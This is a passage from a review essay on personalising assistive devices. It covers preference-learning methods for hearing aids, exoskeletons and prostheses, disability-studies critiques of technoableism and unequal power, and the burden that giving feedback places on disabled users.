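where λ controls how quickly the similarity fades with distance. If λ is 36, settings 6 decibels apart have a correlation of 0.61, and settings 12 decibels apart have a correlation of 0.14. Every score starts with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so the system favours no setting.

The wearer now hears the same sentence at two settings and picks one. As with the Bradley-Terry rule, the system allows for slips, but it uses a bell curve instead of exponentials:

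P(a preferred to b) = Φ((f(a) − f(b)) / (√2 σ))

Here f is the hidden score, σ measures how erratic the answers are, and Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. Statisticians call this a probit likelihood. If σ is 0.71, the denominator is 1, and the user chooses a setting whose score is higher by 1 84% of the time.

If the wearer prefers the prescription to the lower setting, the system applies Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior probability of each possible curve by the probability that someone with that curve would have given this answer. This makes curves that rise from the lower setting to the prescription more likely and curves that fall less likely. The table shows the average score of each setting at each stage.

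| Treble setting | Before any answer | After the prescription beats −6 dB | After the prescription also beats +6 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 dB | 0 | −0.23 | 0.05 |
| Prescription | 0 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| +6 dB | 0 | 0.28 | 0.05 |

After one answer, the +6 setting has the highest average even though the wearer has not heard it, because a curve that rises from −6 to the prescription will often still be high at +6. The system can therefore learn about settings it has never played, which is important when there are thousands of them.

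To choose the next question, Nielsen uses expected improvement. The system takes the best setting heard so far and works out how much each alternative would beat it by on average, counting any outcome in which the alternative is worse as zero. If the difference between the two scores has mean μ and standard deviation s, then

expected improvement = s φ(μ/s) + μ Φ(μ/s)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. For the +6 setting against the prescription, μ is 0.05, s is 0.89 and the expected improvement is 0.38. For the −6 setting, μ is −0.47, s is 0.75 and the expected improvement is only 0.12. The next question therefore compares +6 with the prescription. The formula rewards uncertainty as well as a high average, so the search does not settle on the first setting that does well.

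Suppose the wearer finds +6 too sharp and picks the prescription again. The prescription now leads both alternatives by more than 0.4. The −6 setting has moved up without being played again, because the second answer suggests that less treble is better. The two alternatives are now tied, as each has lost once to the prescription.

The averages in the table are exact, but calculating them exactly becomes impractical after a few more answers. Ni and colleagues and Nielsen both use the Laplace approximation, which finds the most probable curve and fits a bell-shaped distribution around it. Nielsen treats the search as finished when the expected improvement, averaged over all settings, is close to zero. If a wearer keeps contradicting earlier answers, the expected improvement stays high, and the system can report that it has not found a preferred setting.

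Balling and colleagues, who work for Widex and WS Audiology, describe the same approach in a phone app sold with Widex hearing aids. The app adjusts bass, middle and treble in 13 steps each, which gives 2,197 settings and more than 2.4 million possible pairs to compare. It stops after at most 24 comparisons.

### What the hearing-aid trials found

Nielsen tested the method on ten people with hearing loss, aged 35 to 77. They listened to a 32-second clip of a song on repeat and moved a slider to show which of two settings they preferred and by how much. The slider gives the system more information per question than a plain choice. After 30 comparisons the system picked a best setting, and each person then repeated the procedure to test whether it would find a similar one. Finally, each person chose 20 times between the learned setting and the standard one without knowing which was which.

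The system found a preferred setting for eight of the ten participants. The reported significance level implies that each of the eight chose the learned setting at least 18 times out of 20. Of the other two, one could not reliably tell the settings apart, and one kept switching between preferring a rich sound and a flat one. Expected improvement stayed well above zero for both, so the system could have warned a clinician that it had failed. For the eight successes, the estimates were close to their final form about halfway through.

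In a second study, the system set the gain in four pitch bands directly, choosing among 83,521 combinations. Nine of ten people, six of whom had taken part before, preferred the result to the standard setting. However, each person's two runs sometimes produced different settings. For one person, the target for one band differed by nearly 30 decibels between runs, although the aid's actual output in that band differed by less than 5 decibels. Two people volunteered that the settings from their second run were noticeably worse than those from their first. Nielsen used their first-run settings in the final test, which slightly biases the result in the method's favour.

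Both studies used the standard setting for comparison, before any fine-tuning by a clinician, so the results show that the method can improve on a formula but not whether it can improve on a good audiologist. The same is true of the trial by Ni, Lobarinas and Kehtarnavaz, in which eight people with mild to moderate hearing loss compared sentences played against background chatter. To save time, the system treated five pitch bands as independent and learned about all of them at once, so 28 comparisons were enough and training took less than ten minutes. All eight preferred the learned setting, by about six to one on average, and it did not make them any worse at recognising words. The system compares every pair of levels, so it needs no rule for choosing questions. But because it treats the bands as independent, it would miss a preference for, say, strong treble only when the bass is weak.

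All these participants had the impairment the device was for, which is unusual in this field. But they gave their answers in short sessions under controlled conditions, and Nielsen chose music because people form an immediate opinion of its sound quality. Wearers may prefer how a setting sounds without understanding speech any better. In two later laboratory studies that Balling and colleagues describe, wearers rated the learned settings higher for basic audio quality, but significantly higher for comfort in only one study. There was no significant difference in speech clarity in either.

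The best information about daily life in Balling and colleagues comes from a survey of 118 experienced hearing aid wearers, 53 of whom had tried the app. Of those 53, more than 70% had noticed an improvement in at least one place, and almost 80% would recommend it. These are encouraging answers from people using their own judgement outside a laboratory, but there was no comparison group, and people who dislike answering questions on a phone were presumably less likely to try the app. Trainable hearing aids wouldn't put those people off in the same way, since they ask no questions. The survey also doesn't show whether the app kept anyone from giving up their hearing aids.

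### Choosing better questions

A system can also choose questions for what the answers would reveal about the user, rather than to find a better setting, as expected improvement does. In robotics this usually means maximising information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the user's preferences. The best questions are easy for the user to answer, but the system cannot predict the answers. After the first answer in the treble example, the system would ask the wearer to compare −6 with +6 because those two sounds differ most, even though the wearer had already heard and rejected one of them.

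Dennler and colleagues show that the problem gets worse as learning proceeds. Once the system has a good estimate of what the user likes, the most uncertain options are those that the estimate scores equally, and many of these are poor. The estimate keeps improving but the movements the robot shows the user do not, so someone teaching it could reasonably conclude that it was ignoring them.

Evolutionary search, by contrast, produces movements that improve from round to round. In the method called CMA-ES, the system draws a handful of candidate movements from a bell-shaped distribution, and the user ranks them. The system then moves the centre of the distribution towards the highest-ranked movements, stretches it in the directions that have led to improvement, and draws again. However, the movements also become so alike that users struggle to rank them.

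Dennler and colleagues combine the two in a method called CMA-ES-IG. It draws many candidates from the cloud, sorts them into as many groups as there are movements to show, and shows the user the centre of each group. The options are then different enough to rank but still come from the promising region. They tested the method on 100 simulated users over 30 rounds of ranking. When four features described a movement, information gain alone estimated the users' preferences more accurately, with an average score of 0.93 against 0.88 for CMA-ES-IG, where 1 is perfect. With 32 features, CMA-ES-IG scored 0.52 and information gain 0.37. CMA-ES-IG also chose each set of movements in about 5 milliseconds, while information gain took about 6 seconds, long enough for a user to notice.

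They then asked 14 university students to teach a robot arm how to hand over a marker, a cup or a spoon, and a small tabletop robot how to express feelings. On scales from 0 to 8, the students rated CMA-ES-IG 5.2 for how well the robot adapted to them, compared with 4.5 for information gain. They rated its ease of use 5.5, compared with 4.9 for plain CMA-ES. Most students ranked it first. These differences are modest and reflect the experience of teaching, because nobody could check the students' true preferences. The researchers did not recruit people with disabilities, and each student came for a single laboratory study. Someone who answers by eye-tracker or by sipping and puffing on a tube might find it much harder to put three movements in order.

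The number of questions also depends on where the system starts. A Gaussian process usually starts without favouring any setting, but it could start from what other users preferred. *A Review of Machine Learning Approaches for the Personalization of Amplification* (Tasnim, Ni and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that built a prior from 576 comparisons by people with normal and impaired hearing. A model using this prior predicted new listeners' choices better than two other models. For a new user with unusual tastes, however, such a prior could start the system further from the right settings than no prior would.

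### Inferring goals from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain what a person does, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and finds behaviour that scores well on it. The evidence can be a demonstration, a push on the robot's arm, a spoken remark or a set of choices, so the method is more general than learning from comparisons alone. It is also useful for people who would rather show a robot what to do than judge its attempts.

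For hearing aids, the evidence still consists of comparisons. *Personalization of Hearing Aid Fitting Based on Adaptive Dynamic Range Optimization* (Ni, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2022) tested inverse reinforcement learning on ten people with mild to moderately severe hearing loss. Each person made up to 217 comparisons in a sound booth in under two hours, and the system used them to learn how loud that person liked speech to be in each of five pitch bands. Participants then compared the learned setting with the standard one on 30 pairs of sentences. The published totals are 830 preferences for the learned setting and 86 for the standard one, although ten people judging 30 pairs can make only 300 choices. The totals are probably the ten participants' percentages added together, which would make the averages 83% and about 9%. Either way, participants chose the learned setting far more often,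 and their word recognition did not suffer.

Alamdari and colleagues argue that about twenty answers are too few to capture what people want in real, noisy places. They trained a neural network to predict the listener's choices, then used its predictions as the reward for a second learning system, which adjusted the hearing aid. According to Tasnim and colleagues, five people with hearing loss took part, the training data contained 210 pairs, and the participants preferred the result to the prescription. A neural network can represent more complicated tastes than a smooth curve, but it needs more answers. Nielsen's results suggest that the extra answers are unnecessary for a small number of settings and one kind of sound.

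Most of these systems first estimate what the user wants, then act as though the estimate were correct. In an assistance game, the machine learns while it acts. The game models a person and a machine as two players with the same goal, which only the person knows. The machine scores well only if the person gets what they want, so it can do better by watching, asking questions and accepting correction.

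Suppose the hearing aid's software estimates a 70% chance that the wearer on the bench by the playground wants to talk and a 30% chance that they are listening for a child. Cutting the noise is worth 1 in the first case and −4 in the second, and doing nothing is worth 0. Cutting it immediately is therefore worth 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5 on average. Asking first bothers the wearer, with a value of, say, −0.2, but the aid then cuts the noise only if they want that. Asking is therefore worth 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 on average, so the aid should ask. If the chance that the wearer wants to talk were 98%, cutting the noise immediately would be worth 0.90 and asking 0.78, so the aid should cut it without asking. An aid that acted only on the most likely goal would cut the noise in both cases.

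This is an attractive account of what a considerate device would do, and it accounts for the burden of bothering the user, which the comparison methods mostly leave out. But someone has to list the possible goals and decide how bad each mistake would be. If the wearer is enjoying the birdsong and that is not on the list, the calculation will go wrong however carefully the aid asks. The theory also assumes that the person knows their goal and can convey it.

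van de Laar and de Vries (2016), in *A Probabilistic Modeling Approach to Hearing Loss Compensation*, propose something similar in spirit for daily use. Whenever the wearer signals dissatisfaction, the aid tries another setting, which it draws at random in proportion to how likely each setting is to suit them. Engineers call this Thompson sampling. Promising settings come up often and doubtful ones occasionally, and a contented wearer need do nothing. The researchers tested the design in simulation and did not run a clinical trial.

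### Preferences stored as text

Software agents built on language models can store preferences in words. After a conversation, the agent writes a short note, for example that the user does not want reminders while on the phone to her sister. When a similar situation comes up, the agent searches for relevant notes and adds them to the model's input. The model does not change, and the preference lasts as long as the note does. Several commercial chatbots already have this kind of memory.

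A sentence can convey more about a user's preference than a comparison between options can. To learn from choices alone that someone objects to reminders during certain calls, a system would have to present reminders in many situations and detect which ones annoyed her. The note also records the exception in a form that she can read, correct or delete, whereas few hearing-aid wearers could interpret or edit a Gaussian process. The language model in Shankar and colleagues' study also worked from users' own words.

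The drawback of notes is that they don't measure uncertainty. A Gaussian process estimates the uncertainty for each setting, which rises after a contradictory answer, whereas two contradictory notes may both remain in storage until a search happens to retrieve one of them. A language model can also record something the user did not mean, such as a lasting dislike of phone calls after one bad afternoon. A combined system could keep the user's words as notes and use comparisons to determine the numbers, since "a bit slower" does not specify how slow.

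### Exoskeletons and prostheses

Exoskeletons, motorised frames worn on the body, are an obvious use for preference learning because they have so many interacting settings. Engineers often tune them to reduce the energy the wearer uses to walk, but energy use takes a long time to measure, and people don't always like the setting that saves the most. A wearer can say within seconds whether one step felt better than the last. *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* describes the first use of such comparisons to tune walking without crutches in a full lower-body exoskeleton. The 2019 study found small ranges of gaits that its users preferred.

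In *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020) extended the method to many more settings by searching along one line at a time through the space of possible gaits. They found that people differed in the factors underlying their preferences as well as in the settings they chose. *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (2026) criticises some methods for relying on large sets of answers collected in advance, which means people still have to do the work of answering, only earlier. It also describes a method that accounts for the smallest difference a wearer can feel, which should avoid pointless comparisons.

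Preference tuning can fail outright. In *Shortcomings of human-in-the-loop optimization of an ankle-foot prosthesis emulator*, one prosthesis user tried each candidate setting for 23 seconds at a time and said whether it was better or worse than the one before. The participant then compared the learned setting with a generic one and with the search's starting point, and liked the starting point best. This is a single case, but it shows why a trial should include the starting point in the final comparison. Otherwise, a search that made the setting worse could still look successful if the generic setting was poor.

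Other systems personalise a device without asking what the user wants. In *Personalizing exoskeleton assistance while walking in the real world*, Slade, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2022) used wearable sensors to tune an ankle exoskeleton during an hour of walking in public. Their method matched the laboratory methods and found the best settings four times faster, which supports the claim that tuning doesn't have to happen in a clinic.

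Liu and colleagues used a reinforcement learning system to tune a commercial powered knee, adjusting the same four settings that a prosthetist would. Three men without disabilities wore the knee on an adapter and walked up and down a five-metre walkway. The system compared the knee's movement with target angles and changed the settings every six strides. It reached the targets after 1.7 to 4.2 minutes of walking, and the average error fell by between 64% and 90%, depending on the angle. That is much less time than five hours, although the five-hour figure comes from a device with far more settings.

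The researchers had chosen the target angles in advance, so the system learned how to produce a given walk but not whether the wearer liked it. It started with a policy, a rule for turning errors into adjustments, that it had learned from a fourth man on a treadmill. It was due to revise this policy after 12 adjustments, but three of the four trials ended before then, so it learned little about the individual wearers. The old policy worked well enough on new people, which is useful for a busy clinic, but the system would need other information to learn that someone prefers a stiffer knee on stairs.

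Some users may be able to tune a device themselves, without a learning system. In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking* (Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 11 healthy people used a thumbstick to adjust four timings of a hip exoskeleton as they walked on a treadmill. They took about 11 minutes on average to find a setting they liked, and their chosen timings differed by up to 22.5% of a stride's duration. Walking with the chosen setting took 16.6% less energy than walking with the motors exerting no force.

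Customisation of this kind would be much harder with the thousands of combinations of settings in a hearing aid, or for someone who cannot work a thumbstick while walking. The participants also changed one timing at a time in 97.5% of cases, so they could easily have missed a good combination of two changes in timing. A learning system should be better than a person at finding such combinations, but the experiment did not include one for comparison.

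## The case that the cause is unequal power

Many disabled activists look first at who was in charge, and so do many scholars in disability studies, a field that treats disability as a social and political matter. They ask who decided that the person needed the device, who set the terms, and what the person would have lost by refusing. People who blame poor fit or a lack of learning look instead for a fault between the person and the device. But if the terms are bad enough, people may give up a device that works well. They may also keep using a poor one because nobody has offered them anything else.

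### The social model of disability

An early statement of this view came out of a British meeting in November 1975 between the Union of the Physically Impaired Against Segregation (UPIAS), an organisation of disabled people, and the Disability Alliance, an umbrella body that campaigned on disability incomes. *Fundamental Principles of Disability* (UPIAS and Disability Alliance, 1976) summarises the discussion. UPIAS held that "it is society which disables physically impaired people". In its account, an impairment belongs to a person's body, while disability is what society adds by isolating impaired people and shutting them out of work, education and housing. Someone who cannot walk has an impairment, but the steps outside the library disable them. This account later became known as the social model of disability.

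The social model is usually contrasted with the medical model. Ashley Shew, a philosopher of technology and an amputee, describes both in an excerpt from her book *Against Technoableism*, published in Public Seminar (2023). Under the medical model, disability is a problem inside an individual, and a professional's job is to find the therapy or device that solves it. Non-disabled experts therefore decide what disabled people need and which technologies they qualify for. Shew points out that some people with dwarfism are healthy and have trouble only because shelves and counters are too high. She also contrasts an exoskeleton for climbing stairs, which changes the person to suit the building, with a wheelchair, which requires changes to the building.

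Most of the 1975 meeting was about who should speak for disabled people. Both sides had agreed beforehand that disabled people should take control of their own lives, with advice and help from others, and that professionals must commit to promoting that control. UPIAS accused the Alliance of ignoring this, because some 30 experts had worked out its income proposals before disabled people had any say. Peter Townsend, for the Alliance, replied that the experts were there to lend dignity to its letters to the Prime Minister. Vic Finkelstein of UPIAS did not object to the demand for an income, but he thought that organising experts to speak for disabled people would entrench their disability. By the same reasoning, a wheelchair that suits its user in every respect could still be part of the problem if the user had no say in choosing it.

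Disability News Service quotes a circular in which Finkelstein told UPIAS members that the technical solutions for integrating physically impaired people already existed, and that an oppressive society was failing to use them. His claim is more plausible for ramps and lifts than for eye-operated communication devices. The social model also has less to offer people whose main trouble is pain or exhaustion, which would remain even if every building were step-free. UPIAS's wording allows for this, since it describes disability as something imposed on top of impairment.

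### Technoableism

Shew coined the word "technoableism" for a bias she sees in the design and marketing of assistive devices. Shew (2022) explains in *How To Get A Story Wrong* that technoableism combines ableism, a bias in favour of non-disabled ways of living, with a belief in technological progress, so that disability becomes a fault for technology to remove. Designers treat disabled people as an interesting challenge. Even when they talk of empowerment, they assume that disabled people need devices and helpers to empower them, and they do not change the arrangements that gave disabled people less power.

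Shew gives the example of Thaddeus, a boy born without one hand. His mother had put a lot of time and enthusiasm into finding him a prosthetic one, but he told her he did not want it. It would cover the end of his wrist, where he would lose his sense of touch. He had already worked out how to open jars and play baseball. He also thought other children would want to play with his robot hand rather than with him. Engineers might one day answer the first objection by giving the hand a sense of touch. A survey of non-use would count Thaddeus even though engineers could do little about the other two.

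Other cases in Shew's article involve money and stigma. Some wheelchair users loved the iBot, a wheelchair that could raise its user to standing height, but Medicare, Medicaid and private insurers would not cover any of its cost. Shew blames the makers for not understanding how people get medical devices funded. Forearm crutches are mechanically better than underarm crutches and easier on the joints, yet many people use underarm crutches because they associate the forearm kind with long-term disability.

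In a CASTAC blog post (2022), Liz Jackson, Alex Haagaard and Rua Williams use the term "disability dongle" for a prototype that seems to solve a disabled person's problem and comes with a story about a heroic designer. They worry that such stories teach design students to prefer quick fixes to structural change and to ignore others' earlier work.

A person can make these criticisms without opposing assistive devices. Shew walks on a prosthetic leg, and in another excerpt from her book, published by Science Friday, she writes that she does not use every technology aimed at her disabilities and has trouble getting some that she does use. The charge of technoableism is stronger against an exoskeleton whose makers assume that every wheelchair user would rather walk than against a robot that carries a plate across a kitchen. The robot does not try to make its user less disabled, although it could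 still become an excuse for not lowering the counter.

### Independence and interdependence

Designers of assistive devices usually aim to make people more independent. *Interdependence as a Frame for Assistive Technology Research and Design* (Bennett, Brady and Branham, 2018) proposes a complementary aim, interdependence, which means that people create access together and that disabled people contribute to the work, often without anyone noticing. Branham gives the example of a wearable device that directs a blind traveller through an airport, replacing a sighted guide. This is progress if independence is the only aim, but her research in homes, workplaces and public places found that disabled people often rely on collaboration and want it. A traveller who leaves the device at home may prefer to go with a friend.

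The independent living movement of the 1970s and 1980s also expected disabled people to have help. Its members wanted to live outside institutions, with access to schools, shops and paid work, and they objected to having no control over the help they received. Interdependence carries its own risk, since a helper whom the disabled person did not choose and cannot dismiss may end up running their life. Someone in that position could very much welcome a machine that replaces the helper. A designer cannot tell from a diagnosis whether a person would prefer a human helper or a machine, and should probably avoid building a device that removes either option.

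### Eight months in Seattle

The most detailed evidence on power and device use comes from Hsueh, Van Dusen and colleagues (2025), in *Minor Resistance*. They object to treating adoption as a sign of good fit and abandonment as a sign of poor fit, which they argue assumes that using a device is always desirable and that people choose freely.

From February to September 2024, Hsueh and colleagues studied Open Doors for Multicultural Families, a Seattle non-profit that lends assistive devices and helps families find services. Most of the families are immigrants, refugees or people of colour, and about nine in ten have low or very low incomes. Hsueh interned there for five to ten hours a week and observed 12 consultations. The team also held 22 interviews of about 90 minutes each, with 13 families, five case managers, three programme managers and a speech-language pathologist. They describe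 four kinds of agency that families lose when dealing with schools, hospitals, insurers and other funders.

Families lose *definitional* agency when someone else decides what counts as an assistive device. One case manager tried to get a spin disc, a rotating seat that can help an autistic child wind down before bed. The parents could not afford the $250 disc, and funders repeatedly rejected the request because it looked like a toy.

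Losing *assertive* agency means losing the will to ask. The same case manager said that benefits officials humiliated parents by asking whether they really needed the money. After enough of this, some parents waiting for a communication device told her that they were done, and that it was just as well if the device never came.

*Interpretive* agency is the ability to understand one's own situation. A family who spoke Dari, an Afghan language, had applied for an iPad with a communication app for their autistic son, who does not speak. The process involved several services, each with its own timetable, but their case manager kept this from them to spare them stress. Five months later they had heard almost nothing and felt confused and powerless. Hsueh and colleagues think they might have given up if a specialist at the non-profit had not stepped in.

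Families lose *temporal* agency when institutions set the timetable. One mother rang every organisation in a folder from her doctor. Some never replied and others had long waiting lists, and her daughter's condition steadily got worse over those months.

None of these four families had yet obtained what they were asking for, so an abandonment rate would not count them, and a machine that learns from its user could not have helped them.

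### Four kinds of quiet resistance

Hsueh and colleagues also describe how families push back. They borrow from the political scientist James Scott, who wrote about how powerless people drag their feet and feign ignorance to resist authority without openly defying it. They call the families' version "minor resistance" and divide it into four types.

A family practises *selective compliance* when it does what an institution expects in one place and carries on as before everywhere else. For example, a 22-year-old autistic man who does not speak had recently gone back to using an iPad to communicate with teachers and other students. At home he used gestures, simple signs and picture cards, because finding the right icon on the iPad took him a long time. His mother would have preferred the school to provide a sign language interpreter. Hsueh and colleagues ask whom the iPad is assisting, and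 suggest that it makes up for something the school failed to provide.

*Strategic refusal* means turning down help because of what comes with it. The mother of a three-year-old thought his school's iPad worked very well, but she let him use it at home only when she could watch him the whole time, because he might bite it and she was afraid the school would charge her for the damage. She said she would be more relaxed if she had bought it herself. Another mother, who was raising her children alone, decided not to borrow a weighted vest from the non-profit, which exists to help these families, because she might forget to return it and have to pay.

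*Covert disobedience* is going against professional advice without saying so. One mother believed an AAC device had improved the speech of her nine-year-old daughter, who has Down syndrome. (AAC, or augmentative and alternative communication, means tools for people who cannot rely on speech.) The girl's speech therapist then stopped using the device and worked only on spoken language. The mother didn't want to challenge a professional, so she said little and borrowed an AAC device from the non-profit to use at home.

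The last type, *folk bridgecraft*, is improvising while an institution is slow or unhelpful. A father who had waited months for an approved device for his son's mobility impairment adapted an Xbox controller and built simple games to help the boy exercise his fingers.

Usage records alone would give a misleading picture of most of these cases. The school's iPad would show long gaps at home for the 22-year-old and short, rare sessions for the three-year-old. A system that learned from those records might infer that both disliked the app and rearrange its icons. That could help the 22-year-old, who finds the icons slow, but would do nothing for the three-year-old, whose mother was worried about a bill.

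### Lowering the cost of choosing

Hsueh and colleagues conclude that not using a device can be a reasoned choice, and that designers should try to make choosing less of a burden instead of maximising use. The burden includes expense, time, worry and humiliation, and a family may face it whether they accept a device, refuse it or change their minds. The researchers propose a shared catalogue of home-made devices and workarounds, tools that make the rules of insurers and agencies easier to follow, and support for families who organise to change those rules. They also question the common advice to give users more training. The speech-language pathologist they interviewed could not bill for the hours she spent on funding applications, and few people in her position have time for extra training sessions.

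For the three-year-old's family, a simpler remedy than redesigning the device would be for the school to promise not to charge for accidental damage. A researcher could test the explanation by lending the same device to two groups of families on different terms and comparing how much they use it. Because only the terms would differ, any increase in use could not be credited to the device. The Seattle team did not run such a trial, and the mother's remark about buying her own iPad is only a hint of what it might find.

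Matching Person and Technology already takes a person's surroundings into account, and a defender of the fit explanation could rightly count a frightening loan agreement among them. But this makes little difference to the family, because a clinician who learns that a mother fears the bill can't solve the problem by choosing a different tablet.

The study is limited as evidence about abandonment in general. It covers one non-profit in one city and only families already enrolled in its device programme, with no better-off families for comparison. One of the researchers was the non-profit's own device specialist, who led the consultations that the team observed. The four types of resistance cover using a device a little, not using it, using a different one and making one's own, which is nearly everything a family could do. The idea of minor resistance can therefore explain almost any outcome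 after the event, a weakness it shares with a very broad definition of a poor match.

A more awkward limit is that the researchers interviewed parents. A child was present at only two of the 13 family interviews and answered yes-or-no questions through a communication device. The children were between three and 22 years old, and three was the most common age. Shew urges designers to listen to disabled people and not to "their parents or caretakers or other proxy". By that standard, the study is good evidence that parents have little power over institutions, but weak evidence of how much power the children have at home. The mother of the 22-year-old said she liked the effort he made to tell her things with his mouth and gestures. Keeping the iPad out of the house may have been his preference, hers or both. However, a three-year-old can't be interviewed for 90 minutes, and Shew's own story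 about Thaddeus comes from an article by his mother.

### When the device uses AI

The iPads and spin discs in Seattle did not learn anything about their users, but *Cripping AI* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to AI systems. "Crip" is a slur that some disabled people have reclaimed. To "crip" something is to expose the assumptions about normal bodies and minds built into it, and to start from disabled people's experience instead. The paper proposes three tenets.

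The first is to expose disability politics, which means asking whose idea of normal a system reflects. Some captioning software removes stutters by default, although many people who stutter would like the option to keep them. The second is to honour "cripistemologies", the knowledge that comes from living with a disability. Many navigation systems send blind people through the widest open space to avoid obstacles. But people who use a cane find their way partly by the objects they pass, so the widest space can be the hardest to cross.

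The third tenet is to respect "crip labour", the often unseen work that disabled people do to make things accessible. This tenet affects personalisation most directly, because an AI system usually needs recordings or images from a person to adapt to them. Tang and colleagues accept that such methods improve performance, but they worry that developers who rely on them too much will shift the work onto disabled users and neglect the faults of the general system. A fluent speaker can use a speech recogniser at once, while someone who stutters may have to train it first. Training it can be distressing as well as slow, since many people who stutter react strongly to confronting their own stutter.

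Tang and colleagues also doubt that user feedback is enough to judge a system. They cite the deaf scholar De Meulder, who observes that many deaf people have coped with poor interpreters all their lives. They may treat an avatar that signs badly as one more style they have to get used to, and a developer could easily mistake their patience for satisfaction.

*Cripping AI* is mainly an argument, illustrated by the researchers' own earlier work. When people who stutter checked a widely cited set of stuttered speech recordings, they disagreed with the existing labels on more than 25% of the clips. Their labels weren't necessarily right, since even professionals often disagree about where a stutter begins and ends, but a recogniser trained on the old labels has learned what stuttering sounds like to outsiders. In a survey of more than 10,000 deaf signers in China, fewer than 10% could fully understand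 the interpreting on television. Developers often train and test sign language systems on interpreters' signing, so a system could score well and still produce signing that many deaf people cannot follow.

Nobody has yet shown that people keep AI systems longer when developers follow the three tenets. Tang and colleagues call their framework a starting point and acknowledge that it may treat varied experiences too abstractly. One of the four researchers has lived experience of stuttering, and none identifies as deaf or blind. They also note that not all disabled people want to be called "crip".

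### Why fairness may be the wrong frame

Bennett and Keyes (2019) argue in *What is the Point of Fairness?* that making a system work equally well for everyone should not be the central goal. AI researchers usually consider a system fair if it gives the same result for two cases that differ only in disability. When it doesn't, developers tend to look for the fault in the implementation and add more varied training data. Bennett and Keyes object that this leaves the surrounding institutions unchanged. They want researchers to aim for justice, which would mean asking who holds power over whom and repairing past harm.

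Bennett and Keyes first consider software that diagnoses autism from children's faces and behaviour. Clinicians already miss autism more often in girls and in children from ethnic minorities, and software that learns from past diagnoses may repeat the error. More varied data could make the software fairer, but even fairer software would add technical authority to the power that psychiatrists already hold over who counts as autistic. Bennett and Keyes also question whether an earlier diagnosis is always good, since it can lead to harmful therapies.

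The second case is computer vision for blind people. These systems recognise objects from white, Western, middle-class homes better than objects from poorer or non-Western ones, which is plainly unfair. Even if this were corrected, a camera system would still do much of the interpreting that a white cane leaves to its user, so judgement would move from the blind person to an expensive commercial product whose workings they cannot inspect. People also tend to trust such systems more than they should. Better recognition of people and objects could also make surveillance easier to justify.

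The argument shows that fairness is not enough, but it is less convincing as a reason to give fairness a minor role. A blind woman whose phone fails to recognise the food in her kitchen has a problem that better data would solve this year, while changing the institutions around her might take decades. Bennett and Keyes themselves say that applying fairness is better than doing nothing. Their point is harder to dismiss for personalised systems, because a robot could learn every user's preferred speed with equal accuracy and still give none of them a say in whether it records them.

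Builders can also settle such matters without noticing, through the definition of disability they start from. Newman-Griffis, Rauchberg and colleagues (2022), in *Definition drives design*, imagine AI tools that read the same medical records under different definitions. A tool based on the medical model would look for diagnoses and impairments, while one based on the social model would look for barriers in the person's surroundings as well as limits on what they can do. Their thought experiments concern healthcare decisions and benefit claims, but the same choice arises for a kitchen robot, which might record how weak its user's grip is or which cupboards are too high.

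### Bad devices and unequal power

Some devices fail because they work badly, and changing who holds power would not fix them. The first-time hearing-aid users in São Paulo got their aids from a publicly funded service, so nobody had to persuade an insurer, but some did not wear one or both aids because the sound was uncomfortable. Thaddeus's complaint about losing his sense of touch was also partly about engineering.

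Defenders of the power explanation can reply that bad design and unequal power often occur together, because the people who know what is wrong with a device had no say in making or choosing it. The inventors of sign language gloves, for example, put sensors on the hands to turn signs into English, but signers also use facial expressions and body movements, which the gloves miss. Any fluent signer could have pointed this out at the start. The gloves also require the deaf person to wear equipment so that a hearing person need not learn to sign. Tang and colleagues report that deaf communities objected strongly.

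The same goes for voice assistants that cut people off when they stutter. Anyone would call this a malfunction, and it happens because developers built the systems around fluent, fast speech. In Seattle, the speech-language pathologist told Hsueh and colleagues that school districts tend to pick one or two communication devices, usually based on cost, and recommend them for nearly every child. Most communication devices are also designed for English speakers, but many of the families spoke hardly any English. If a child abandons one of these devices because it does not suit them, malfunction and unequal power are both correct explanations.

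Poor fit and unequal power can nevertheless occur separately. The iBot had users who loved it and insurers who would not pay for it, while a considerate clinic that lets patients decide everything can still make an earmould that hurts. Many cases in between are hard to classify from the available evidence. Phillips and Zhao found that people were more likely to abandon a device if nobody had considered their opinion when choosing it, which is consistent with either cause. If the problem was fit, the clinician lacked useful information that a good questionnaire could have supplied. But if the problem was power, a questionnaire will not keep many more devices in use unless people can also overrule the clinician.

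## How much feedback users can give

Anyone who teaches a device does work that the device was meant to save. Answering questions for a few minutes takes most people little effort, but someone who tires quickly or types with their eyes may put more effort into answering than the device then saves them. The user burden of a system is the time, effort, fatigue and attention it requires, including this teaching. If the burden is too great, personalisation could give people a new reason to abandon the system.

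### Three ways of asking

Shankar and colleagues measured how burdensome three ways of asking were for the ten adults with paralysis who watched the kitchen videos. The participants' average age was 45. On a standard measure of independence, they averaged 48 out of 91 on the physical scale and 34 out of 35 on the cognitive scale. Each person used all three methods, in an order that varied between participants.

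In the questionnaire, participants chose a level for the robot's settings in seven situations, which took 4 minutes 10 seconds on average. To give comments, they watched the task stage by stage and said or typed what they thought. This took 6 minutes 16 seconds, and the comments averaged 73 words, ranging from 4 to 226. The third method was to compare every possible pair of options, 153 in all, and nobody finished. The researchers stopped each session after 30 minutes to prevent extreme fatigue, by which time participants had made about 41 comparisons. At that pace, the full set would have taken nearly two hours.

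Participants also rated each method for mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they felt they had done. Comments did better than comparisons on all six. They were also less mentally and physically demanding than the questionnaire, but slightly worse for effort and frustration. Shankar and colleagues attribute the last two results to one participant who had come straight from the comparisons and was exhausted. Leaving that person out reverses both results, so the study can't really show whether comments or the questionnaire were more tiring.

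### From a comment to a rule

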